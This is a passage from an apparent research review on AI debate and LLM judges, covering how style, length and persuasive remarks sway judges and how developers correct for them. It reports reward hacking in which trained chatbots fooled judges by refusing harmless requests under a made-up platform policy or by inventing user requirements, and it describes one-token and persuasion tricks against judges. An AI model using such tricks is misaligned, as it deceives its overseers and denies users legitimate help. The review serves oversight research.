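Better ratings of the debaters don't show which one is right in a given debate. The dishonest ice cube argument has 71 words and the honest one 50, so the length difference as a share of the total is $z=21/121=0.17$. Suppose the judge gives the dishonest side a 54% chance of being right, and the length coefficient for this judge is 1. Subtracting 0.17 from the log-odds lowers that chance to just under 50%, which changes the verdict to the correct answer. But the judge may not have cared about length and may have fallen for the shifting meaning of "displaces", in which case the correction was right by luck. If the honest debater had written the 21 extra words, to explain why the bubble doesn't matter, the same correction would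 have lowered the honest side's score.

### Correcting the training reward

Training is more forgiving of errors in single debates, because the debaters learn from thousands of them. If $r$ is the proposer's share of the verdicts, as in the scheme of Kenton and colleagues, a style-corrected reward would be

$$r'=\sigma\Big(\ln\frac{r}{1-r}-\gamma z\Big).$$

If the proposer wins six of eight votes and style contributes 0.35 to its log-odds, the correction lowers its reward from 0.75 to 0.68 and raises the critic's from 0.25 to 0.32. The game stays zero-sum because the style difference has the opposite sign for the critic. A unanimous verdict has infinite log-odds, so the correction would leave it unchanged unless the developer first added, say, half a vote to each side. Solutions and critiques also naturally differ in length, so each should be compared with a typical text of its own kind.

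A simpler scheme deducts a fixed amount from a debater's score for each word. Suppose that 100 words of padding raise a critic's share of the vote by three percentage points. Deducting three points per 100 words cancels that gain, while a 100-word explanation that wins ten points still gains seven. Unlike the word cap of Kenton and colleagues, this leaves room for nuance, since a critic who needs more words can use them and accept the deduction.

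Dubois and colleagues cite related work from 2023 and 2024 in which chatbot developers trained a reward model to predict an answer's length alongside its quality, so that they could separate the two. Dubois and colleagues thought their own correction could also be used in RLHF, but left that to others.

Debate training creates problems that a leaderboard doesn't. When a model argues against a copy of itself, the two strengths cancel out of the formula, leaving only the style and truth terms. Without an answer key, developers can't include the truth term. Anything that separates winners from losers and tends to come with length, including better evidence, would then be counted as an effect of length. If honest debaters usually have more evidence, the correction would penalize them for it. Coefficients from matched pairs would avoid this problem, but developers would have to build new pairs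 as the debaters' style changed.

Debaters would also adapt to the correction. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found its style coefficients fairly stable between April and July 2025, but debaters in training change their behaviour in response to the reward. If a judge's preference for length levels off, as the tanh in AlpacaEval assumes, a fixed penalty per word will be too low for short arguments and too high for long ones, and debaters will pad their arguments until an extra word gains no more from the judge than it loses to the penalty. They could also reproduce the truncation trick by writing one line whenever their case was weak, so that the fit would attribute their losses to brevity.

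The easiest response would be to switch to a feature that nobody measures. The life jacket in the dishonest ice cube argument involves no heading, bold type, list or emoji, and a tone classifier might well label it neutral. A correction with all of Arena's style terms would adjust for its few extra words but otherwise treat it as plain argument.

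## The case for instructing and training the judge

The remedies so far do not change the judge. Word limits and rewriting can remove part of the honest debater's case, and a score correction misses any feature that nobody measured. A better judge would avoid both problems, because debaters could write as they liked without gaining anything from rhetoric. For example, a judge who notices that "displaces" has two meanings in the iceberg argument will reject it, with or without the life jacket.

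The order of the answers swayed older models but barely affected the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested. Those newer judges reacted more strongly to emotional tone, however, so developers can't count on general progress to remove every weakness.

### Telling the judge to ignore rhetoric

The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the judge's instructions. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried an instruction that began "Ignore any attempts to persuade you for a higher score." They added seven kinds of persuasive remarks to mathematics solutions with deliberate errors, and had 14 models score the solutions from 0 to 5. One remark was that 93% of people agreed with the solution. The most effective kind was a claim that the judge had approved similar reasoning before, which raised scores by 3.55% on average, counting only the cases where scores rose.

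That average leaves out the cases where the remark lowered scores. GPT-4o's scores fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of remark and benchmark and rose in the rest. The typical effect was also small, such as a rise from 3.57 to 3.63, although pairs of remarks raised one model's scores by as much as 10.6%.

The instruction to ignore persuasion helped against some remarks, including the appeal to past approval, but did little against remarks that asked the judge to reward effort or told it that a model designed to value logic would naturally agree. Hwang and colleagues tested the instruction on one mid-sized 2024 model and one benchmark, so the result may not hold for newer judges. But the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked down padded answers despite an instruction to ignore length. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also told the judge in their training runs to ignore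 persuasive language, but a model training without an opponent still exploited the judge.

### Rubrics and required reasoning

A judge can be given a rubric, which has it score an answer on separate criteria, or be required to write out its analysis before the verdict. Both methods are meant to keep an overall impression from deciding the verdict. Soumik tested a rubric of accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, as well as step-by-step analysis and a position swap, in which the judge reads the two answers in both orders and declares a tie if its verdicts differ.

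Soumik measured how often the verdicts matched human preferences on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. Combining all three methods raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 percentage points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71%. Step-by-step analysis alone raised Claude's by 7.3 points. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance. Flash with the combined method had the highest agreement of any configuration, and it cost about a fifteenth as much as the best configuration with a more expensive model.

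Agreeing with people about chatbot answers is quite different from finding the truth in a debate. A rubric can also let presentation influence the judge again, since the life jacket might well earn the dishonest argument a point for clarity. Soumik's judges gave their verdict separately from their scores, so they did not have to choose the answer they had scored higher.

A judge's written reasoning is also a poor record of why it decided as it did. *The Silent Judge* swapped labels such as "expert" between answers, had judges justify their verdicts, and checked whether the justifications mentioned the labels. Its subtitle describes the bias it found as "unacknowledged". Hwang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning tended to increase the effect of persuasive remarks, because the judge worked them into its justification.

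### Judges that check and judges that summarize

Elasky and colleagues looked at what judges do with an opponent's argument. Their proposer wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle, and their critic was free to agree or disagree. The judge, a weaker model than the debaters, then labelled the answer correct or incorrect. They scored judges by macro-F1. For each label,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

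where $P$ is the share of the judge's uses of that label that are right, and $R$ is the share of cases deserving the label that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two $F_1$ scores. A judge that approved every answer in one of their settings would have been 60.8% accurate but scored only 0.378.

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. The table gives the gains in hundredths of macro-F1. The gain from debate is relative to consultancy, and the gain from one critique is relative to showing the judge only the answer. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

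| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Gain from one critique | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +17.7 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +14.0 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 82% | 31% |
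| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 67% | 53% |

On the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. On the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarized the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of testing it. In one of these debates, a program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the correct output was 1. The critic pointed to that input, but the judge drew up a table that wrongly claimed the program had a special rule for 0, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

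A single critique gave most of the benefit. On the three pairings where debate helped, verdicts with and without rebuttals matched in 94% to 99% of cases, so Elasky and colleagues suggest a shorter procedure of one answer, one critique and one verdict. However, the study tested only five pairings, and another model estimated the checking rates from the transcripts without human validation.

The strongest support for improving the judge comes from a rerun in which Elasky and colleagues kept the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts and replaced the 35B judge with a 122B one. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate. The stronger judge could do on its own most of what the critic had done for the weaker one. But debate is meant for questions where no judge as strong as the debaters is available or trusted.

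Better instructions were harder to find. The original prompt told judges to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased and demand a concrete failing input before rejecting a program. Some judges responded by inventing failures. In one case, a judge rejected a program that both debaters agreed was correct, citing a bug that its code ruled out. Removing these instructions raised the 35B judge's macro-F1 in consultancy from 0.692 to 0.774. Removing them lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, partly because that judge produced more malformed verdicts. The same prompt can therefore help one judge and hurt another, so developers have to test each prompt on the judge that will use it.

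A June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which added mathematics problems, reported gains on five of eight pairings. It also found that judges often seemed to be "rubber stamping" the critic, although they were prompted to verify the solution themselves. The 35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop may be because critics tend to fail on harder questions.

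A commenter objected that letting the critic agree made the method a "scaffolded grader" instead of adversarial debate, and that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point. They replied to the second that plain accuracy had also risen, by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three original pairings where debate helped.

They advise prompting judges to compare how each side frames the problem and to name the check that would best distinguish the two. In the ice cube debate, that check is whether "displaces" counts the space the air took up. They did not test this advice.

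### Training on pairs where style and correctness disagree

Developers can also train a judge on pairs in which the polished argument is the wrong one. Suppose the judge's preference for the correct argument is $a+bz$, where $a$ is the weight it gives to correctness, $b$ is the weight it gives to polish, and $z$ is $+1$ if the correct argument is the more polished one and $-1$ if the wrong one is. Training minimizes the average of

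$$-\ln\sigma(a+bz).$$

At $b=0$, the slope of this average with respect to $b$ is $-(1-\sigma(a))\,\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the average of $z$ over the pairs. If the polished argument is always wrong, $\bar z=-1$ and the slope is positive, so training pushes $b$ below zero and the judge learns to count polish against an argument. Training leaves $b$ at zero only if the set is balanced, with $\bar z=0$. To balance the set, a developer would need vivid and plain versions of both ice cube arguments, and should pair the vivid version of each with the plain version of the other.

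Unbalanced training data may help explain why the 2026 judges marked down correct answers that contained padding or invented citations, though Lukassen and colleagues did not examine how those judges were trained.

Training a judge has worked most clearly against a crude trick, in which a response contains nothing but an opener such as "Solution" or a colon. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that model judges often gave such responses high rewards, and that models trained on those rewards collapsed into producing them. Step-by-step reasoning and majority votes did not reliably help. Larger judges were sometimes easier to fool, because they solved the problem themselves and then approved their own solution. Zhao and colleagues added about 20,000 empty responses, labelled wrong, to a judge's training data. Across five benchmarks, the retrained judge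 almost never accepted an empty response, and it still agreed with GPT-4o on 96% of genuine answers. However, they already knew the trick when they trained against it, and a debater in training may find one that nobody has seen.

*R-Align* is a method for training judges not to reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. A judge who sides with the honest debater in the ice cube debate because its argument is shorter may get the next debate wrong. In *R-Align*'s experiments, chatbots degenerated more when the judge that trained them was often right for bad reasons. The method therefore trains the judge on correct explanations as well as correct verdicts, and penalizes reasoning that relies on irrelevant features.

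### Calibration on human verdicts

Calibration adjusts the judge's probabilities to match a sample of human verdicts. A standard form is

$$p'=\sigma\Big(\alpha+\beta\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\Big),$$

where $p$ is the judge's original probability. The constant $\alpha$ corrects a lean towards one side, and a $\beta$ below 1 tempers overconfidence. With $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.5$, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%. The lean matters because Elasky and colleagues found that most of their judges' errors consisted of approving wrong answers, and a negative $\alpha$ would make approval harder to earn.

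If $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is positive, this adjustment never changes which of two arguments the judge rates higher. A non-zero $\alpha$ can reverse close verdicts. With $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=1$, for example, a confidence of 55% becomes 43%. Such reversals help only if the people who supply the verdicts are reliable. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was right far more often than people were, so matching the model to those people could have made it less accurate. Developers could instead calibrate on questions with known answers, but they would have to assume that the judge makes similar errors on questions without known answers.

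There is little evidence on training human judges. The free-text debates of Barnes and colleagues remained unreliable even with more capable and motivated judges. Irrelevant neuroscience swayed both novices and neuroscience students, so a little training may not be enough either. In the detective-story debates, judges who spotted the manipulated side voted for it less often, which suggests that practice in spotting manipulation might help. But they may have been better judges to begin with. None of these studies trained people to resist rhetoric and then tested them on new debates.

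### Panels of judges

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of them is right

$$0.7^3+3(0.7^2)(0.3)=0.784$$

of the time. If the same rhetoric fools all three at once, the panel is no better than one judge. Polling one model repeatedly, as Kenton and colleagues did with their eight verdicts, reduces chance errors but leaves that model's biases in place.

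Research on panels of different models has given mixed results. Soumik cites Verga and colleagues (2024), who found that panels of varied models judged more reliably than a single model, and Ma and colleagues (2025), who found that adding perspectives sometimes amplified a bias. In tests by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting helped people a great deal but models hardly at all, probably because people make more varied mistakes than models trained on similar data.

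### An improved judge under training

A judge that does well on a fixed test may still fail when a model is trained against it for weeks and learns to exploit its weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They had a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, score answers from 0 to 9 and treated its scores as the ground truth. They trained smaller judges to predict those scores, froze them, and trained three small chatbots to get high scores from each judge.

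Judges that gave a score without reasoning failed at every size. The chatbots ended up with nearly full marks from the judge used to train them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b first rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised an untrained judge's agreement with it from 42 to 61 on a scale where 100 is perfect, and a trained judge's from 88 to 90, but the chatbots exploited the trained judge just as before. Agreement on a fixed test therefore did not reliably predict whether chatbots trained against a judge would exploit it.

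Judges did better when they reasoned before scoring, especially at length. One that wrote about 980 tokens per verdict reached an agreement of 89, compared with 80 for one that wrote 43, which the chatbots also exploited more. Judges also needed to train on gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning, since those trained only to match its scores failed like those without reasoning. With the best judges, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the chatbots kept rising to the end.

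After 700 to 1,000 training steps, a chatbot based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse harmless requests, such as one for a 350-word essay on good habits. It claimed that a platform policy forbade them, made up the text of that policy, and added a note that its refusal was correct. All 100 inspected outputs used this strategy, and gpt-oss-120b scored them highly. The reasoning judges had resisted simple exploitation for longer, but the chatbot eventually learned to fool both them and the model used as ground truth.

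The judges' instructions already contained rules against such tricks. Liu, Yu and colleagues added rules against this exact pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and was the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the chatbot beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 89.6% of comparisons, a higher score than Gemini 2.5's. It won only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the chatbots built on two other models did not do as well. Still, a panel of the training judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 could often have agreed unanimously on the wrong verdict.

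A second version is closer to debate because the judge compared two answers and chose the better one. The resulting chatbot scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, even after Arena-Hard's style control. It had learned to add requirements to the user's request that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's and mark the other answer down. Adjusting for length or formatting would not have corrected this, because the invented requirements are false claims about the task.

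Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that developers will probably have to keep training the judge on new tricks, revising its prompts and rubrics, and using several judges. Someone has to notice each trick first, and people can spot a made-up policy far more easily than a word that changes meaning partway through an argument. In both versions, the chatbot also had no opponent who could tell the judge that the policy did not exist or that the user had never asked for the extra requirements.

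## The case for free argument checked by an opponent

Supporters of free argument would let debaters write as vividly and confidently as they like, because each side gains by exposing the other's tricks. An opponent could have exposed the invented platform policy, for example, even if nobody had noticed the trick beforehand, written a rubric against it or retrained the judge.

### Why an opponent might be enough

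A paraphraser helps by cancelling any difference in how much credit the two arguments get for presentation. Two copies of the same model should be about equally good at rhetoric, so that difference may already be close to zero on average, and leaving out the paraphraser avoids the risk that it damages the content. This works less well when one side is easier to argue rhetorically. In the ice cube question, a debater can use the picture of a life jacket to argue for the wrong answer, but has only a rule about weights to argue for the right one.

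Debaters' skill may also favour the truth. Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, at least with a length cap and checked quotations. A plausible reason is that a skilled debater can keep finding facts that support the correct answer, but has to avoid facts when defending the wrong one.

Supporters can also point to the tasks researchers want to use debate for. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation that the person who asked for it can't assess. Such a report often has no single source text to check quotations against, and a tight word limit would cut many of the important reasons.

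All of this requires that the honest debater can find the flaw in the other side's case and that the judge can recognize it when shown. Suppose the honest debater finds and explains the flaw in a fraction $f$ of debates, and the judge recognizes it in a fraction $g$ of those. In all other debates the judge is right with probability $b$. If we ignore false objections that fool the judge, accuracy is

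$$fg+(1-fg)\,b.$$

With $f=0.8$, $g=0.7$ and $b=0.5$, the judge is right 78% of the time. If rhetoric lowers $b$ to 0.4, accuracy falls to about 74%, a loss of about four points, compared with ten for a judge without an opponent's help. But if rhetoric also distracts the judge from the objection, so that $g$ falls to 0.5, accuracy drops to 64%. Much of the disagreement about filters is therefore about $g$, and whether a judge swayed by a vivid argument can still take in a plain reply.

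Either fraction can be close to zero. Beth Barnes was confident that the argument about the two water pipes was wrong but couldn't say where the error was. Kenton and colleagues write that checking a solution in mathematics may mean deriving the answer independently, which is much harder than spotting one faulty step and removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. On the judge's side, Elasky and colleagues reported that debate beat their baselines when the weak judge was above a certain capability level.

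### Human debaters

Michael and colleagues studied debates between skilled people and labelled each wrong verdict with one or more causes. Judges got about 24 of the 154 debates wrong, and the researchers blamed rhetoric and style for 8% of those errors, or about two debates. Far more often, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater (38%) or followed a false intuition that the dishonest debater had encouraged (29%). Rhetoric also accounted for 8% of the errors in consultancy, which has no opposing debater. The counts are tiny, but they give no sign that the opponent kept rhetoric in check.

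In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped the debate after one round or right after changing sides, so the honest debater never got to answer the point that had swayed the judge. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations.

Consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, yet judges learned less from them. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story, compared with 4.0 rounds and 5.8% for consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that the opponent also helped because a claim becomes more credible when an opponent could have refuted it and didn't, even if no quotation supports it.

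Judges typically ruled against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. This makes bluffing risky for dishonest debaters, but it hurt honest debaters too. In 8% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied because it thought this would help.

These debates were far from free argument, since turns were limited to 750 characters and quotations were certified. The judges could also question the debaters, and they started with no strong opinion about the stories. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the dishonest debaters may have missed their best strategies or given up too easily. If so, the 84% accuracy is partly due to weak opposition.

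### Trained debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested whether debaters trained only to win would help the judge. The experiment used Llama 3 8B, a small model even then, and the same collection of stories. Each side wrote two speeches with verified quotes, the second after seeing the opponent's first.

During training, the model wrote two alternative speeches at each of its turns. The researchers played both versions out to the end and scored each speech by the judge's final confidence in the speaker's side. They then adjusted the model to make the higher-scoring speech more likely. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had trained on human verdicts, partly because the original sided with the consultant 72% of the time.

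The debaters' estimated win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by four percentage points. Consultants also learned to win a larger share of verdicts, up from 36% to about half, but the judge became no more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues also separated the things an opponent adds. The table gives accuracy averaged over all stages of training.

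| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's speeches | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's speeches separately, with the two judgments averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides' speeches together, without replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides' speeches together, with replies | 77% |

Seven of the nine points came from hearing the other side, before either debater had replied. Verdicts were as accurate when each debater gave one speech, with no chance to reply, as when each gave two. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues also found, with far stronger models, that rebuttals made verdicts no better or worse. These results count against the claim that the opponent protects the judge by exposing rhetoric. Either the debaters were not refuting each other effectively or the judge was not using the refutations.

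An opponent did change what the models learned, however. After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, judge the same models. Debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned to please one judge. Repetition and unsupported claims work less well when the judge can compare them with an opponent's evidence, even if the opponent never mentions them. But these debaters had a better way to win than rhetoric because they could quote from a story, and they would not have that option in a debate without a source text.

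### Beliefs and controversial claims

The 2025 study that found models most persuasive when defending their own beliefs used questions of opinion, which have no answer key. The advantage it found helps the truth only when the model's beliefs are true, because a model that believed a false answer would have the same advantage when defending it.

Results from Arnesen and colleagues fit this. Before training their debate model to win, they let it choose which answer to defend, and it chose the correct one 66% of the time. Judges were right in 82.5% of debates on the questions where it chose correctly and 65.7% on the others. The others were presumably also harder, so the model's belief can't explain the whole gap. Debate still beat single consultancy on those harder questions, by 65.7% to 56.7%.

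Judges have mistaken beliefs as well. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change to compare judges who held mainstream views with sceptics. All five types of judge were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, one of them by 19 points. The most accurate judges were models playing a described person. They were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew that description and 77.3% when they didn't. Adapting an argument to its audience is a basic technique of rhetoric, and here it didn't make verdicts less accurate when both sides could use it. Human judges might react differently, since a model may not be attached to the beliefs of the person it is playing.

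### People and models in debates without quotations

Carro and colleagues came closer to free argument. Their two debaters, both Claude Opus 4.5, had no hidden text to quote from, but some limits remained. Each debater wrote three turns of up to 100 words. They wrote at the same time because the earlier study of debaters' beliefs had found that speaking second was an advantage. Each also had to stay consistent with a general position on the topic, because Carro and colleagues feared that two models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge on the same claim in different words.

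One debate concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The honest debater had to argue that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. It cited Concorde, which it said began commercial service in 1976, and a 1973 ban over sonic booms. The dishonest debater had to argue that the government had funded research and then concluded that the idea was not viable. It said, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," which is memorable but false, because governments can ban things in advance. But a good opponent would have pointed out that, by the honest debater's own dates, the ban came three years before the service it was supposed to hold back.

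Each of the 507 participants judged one debate or consultancy. They chose between two statements, gave their confidence, read the exchange and chose again. Of the 92 people in the basic debate condition, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. Of the 80 in consultancy, where there was no opponent, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy didn't make people more accurate, but it raised their average confidence the most, from 57% to 73%. Debate raised it from 58% to 68%.

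The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had written the false statements to be plausible, and people began below chance. They ended with 53 right answers out of 92, and 92 coin tosses would produce at least 53 heads about 9% of the time. Debate corrected many misconceptions, but it did not make these judges reliable. Also, no domain experts had checked the statements.

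Readers' confidence after a debate somewhat predicted whether their verdicts were right. When Carro and colleagues pooled several groups who had read debates, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% among people who were at least 85% confident. These people made up 27.6% of the sample, so a developer could train on only the confident verdicts but would have to discard most of the data.

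Another 89 people read a debate and then judged a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which might mean that what they learned carried over, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%.

Model judges were much more accurate at the start and gained less from debate. With no belief assigned to them, they chose the right statement about 80% of the time before any debate. GPT-5.2 improved, but the changes for Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were small enough to be chance. All three small open models got worse, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. Its $g$ in the formula was probably very low, and two fluent arguments only confused it.

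The researchers also assigned some model judges a general belief about each topic, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, while the human judges already held their beliefs. The table shows how often judges with a wrong general belief picked the right specific statement.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
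| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

Debate seems to have strengthened the mistake for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2. The instructions may partly explain this, because each judge was told to answer authentically from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model could reasonably give the first instruction more weight.

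Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when judges have to give up a belief. They also cite earlier work suggesting that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to need their arguments, and the small models may have been too weak to follow them. People don't fit this pattern easily, since they still benefited even though the gap between them and Opus 4.5 was presumably the widest. Because the debaters were assigned their statements, the experiment tested ordinary falsehoods. A debater free to choose its own falsehood might pick the one that is hardest to refute.

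A further result challenges the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven model judges discuss their verdicts after reading a debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The identical judges seem to have followed the majority whether or not it was right. These discussions are a weaker test of the premise than a debate because they had no opponents rewarded for finding errors. Still, they suggest that free argument favours the truth only under certain conditions.

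### How free the argument was

These experiments support having an opponent more clearly than they support free argument. Khan et al. and Michael et al. capped the length of turns and used verified quotes, Carro et al. capped the length of turns, and Arnesen et al. used verified quotes. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov et al., 2026, Transactions on Machine Learning Research) examines free-form debate directly.

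There is some indirect evidence that looser formats help. Two studies from 2022 used the same collection of stories as Michael and colleagues and found that debates of one or two turns did not help human judges. Michael and colleagues let debates run until the judge ended them, and they attribute their better result partly to the debates' length and the judge's freedom to ask questions. But judges in the 2022 studies could also read the story for a short time, so they depended less on the debaters. Arnesen and colleagues found no benefit from a second turn, although their judge was a model and could not ask questions.

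Training seems to make the drawbacks of unrestricted argument worse. When Kenton and colleagues trained critics, the opposing model did not stop them from being long-winded, but a word limit did, and it also made the training more stable.

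## Whether content can be separated from presentation

Word limits, neutral rewriting and style corrections all assume that someone can tell an argument's content from its presentation. If nobody can, a neutral rewrite only replaces the debater's rhetoric with the paraphraser's, and a style correction removes part of the argument.

### Thoughts and their colouring

The logician Gottlob Frege made the classic case for separation in *Sense and Reference* (1892, translated 1948). He held that two expressions can differ in three ways. First, they can refer to different things. Second, they can refer to the same thing but present it differently, as "morning star" and "evening star" do. Someone who doesn't know that these are one body could accept a sentence about the first and reject the same sentence about the second, so the two sentences express different thoughts. Third, two expressions can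 differ only in the images and feelings they call up, which includes the "coloring and shading" of eloquent writing. Frege thought a translation should differ from the original only in this third way, which would also be a fair instruction for a trusted paraphraser.

*Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring* (Sander, 2019) collects further examples. "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" express the same thought, as do sentences that differ only in using "but" instead of "and". Sander reconstructs several tests for colouring from such cases. Colouring is not part of what the speaker asserts, it cannot make a true sentence false, and it does not affect what follows logically. For example, "cur" may reveal that the speaker dislikes the dog, but the sentence is true as long as the dog howled the whole night.

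A working test for debates is that presentation is whatever can change without affecting what would make the argument true or well supported. In the dishonest ice cube argument, "the physics leaves no room for doubt" is presentation because deleting it has no such effect. The word "displaces" is content because replacing it with "takes up room" changes what would make the argument true.

The words "well supported" make this test stricter than Frege's. If one debater writes that a study was small but carefully run, and the opponent writes that it was carefully run but small, both sentences are true in the same circumstances. The first still encourages the judge to trust the study, and the second to doubt it. A paraphraser who followed Frege could rewrite both as "The study was small. It was carefully run," which would remove each debater's claim about which fact outweighs the other. Frege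 would probably not have minded, since Sander quotes him saying that what is essential depends on one's purpose, and his purpose was logic. For a judge, who has to weigh evidence, "but" is part of the argument.

### Arguments addressed to an audience

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* supports both sides. He says that speakers ought in fairness to rely on the facts alone, and that delivery and style matter because of the defects of the listeners. He adds that nobody teaches geometry in fine language. But he also thinks that a good metaphor teaches the listener something, and that antithesis works like a logical argument because it sets opposites side by side, as a refutation does.

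In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca contrast argument with formal proof. A proof is valid whoever reads it, but a speaker who argues is trying to win the agreement of an audience, and has to start from what that audience already accepts. The speaker must also choose what to mention, and whatever the speaker dwells on gains "presence" in the listeners' minds. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca call a figure of speech argumentative if it changes how the audience sees the matter, and an ornament if it doesn't. The same figure could therefore be content for one judge and decoration for another.

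Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca distinguished persuading a particular audience from convincing a "universal audience" of all reasonable people. This restores something like the working test, since a feature that would sway one judge but no reasonable person counts as presentation. However, developers can test a feature only on particular judges.

Jeanne Fahnestock argued in *Rhetorical Figures in Science* (1999) that some rhetorical figures are compact forms of particular inferences. One is the chain in which each clause repeats a word from the one before. The dishonest ice cube argument has this shape after trimming: the remaining ice settles deeper, and ice that sits deeper displaces more water. The repeated "deeper" joins the two steps, though it looks like a stylistic habit. A paraphraser who varied the wording could hide the link that the honest debater needs to attack.

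### Ninety per cent survive, ten per cent die

Framing is the hardest test of whether content can be separated from presentation, because two equivalent frames can lead people to different decisions. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found that people were more attracted to surgery, relative to radiation therapy, when told the probability of living instead of the probability of dying. A later review of 40 experiments, *Describing treatment effects to patients*, found that people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery under the survival wording. By the working test, the wording is pure presentation, because saying that 90% survive is equivalent to saying that 10% die.

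However, speakers don't choose their wording at random. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, describe experiments from 2003 in which McKenzie and Nelson showed people a cup filled halfway. People were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had started full, and listeners who heard "half empty" were more likely to infer that it had started full. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore proposed a stricter standard than logical equivalence. Two frames are information equivalent only if the listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used.

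Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $p$ be the fact that 90% survive, $u$ the wording the speaker chose, and $H$ the hypothesis that 90% is better than usual for such treatments. Then

$$\frac{P(H\mid p,u)}{P(\neg H\mid p,u)}=\frac{P(H\mid p)}{P(\neg H\mid p)}\cdot\frac{P(u\mid H,p)}{P(u\mid \neg H,p)}.$$

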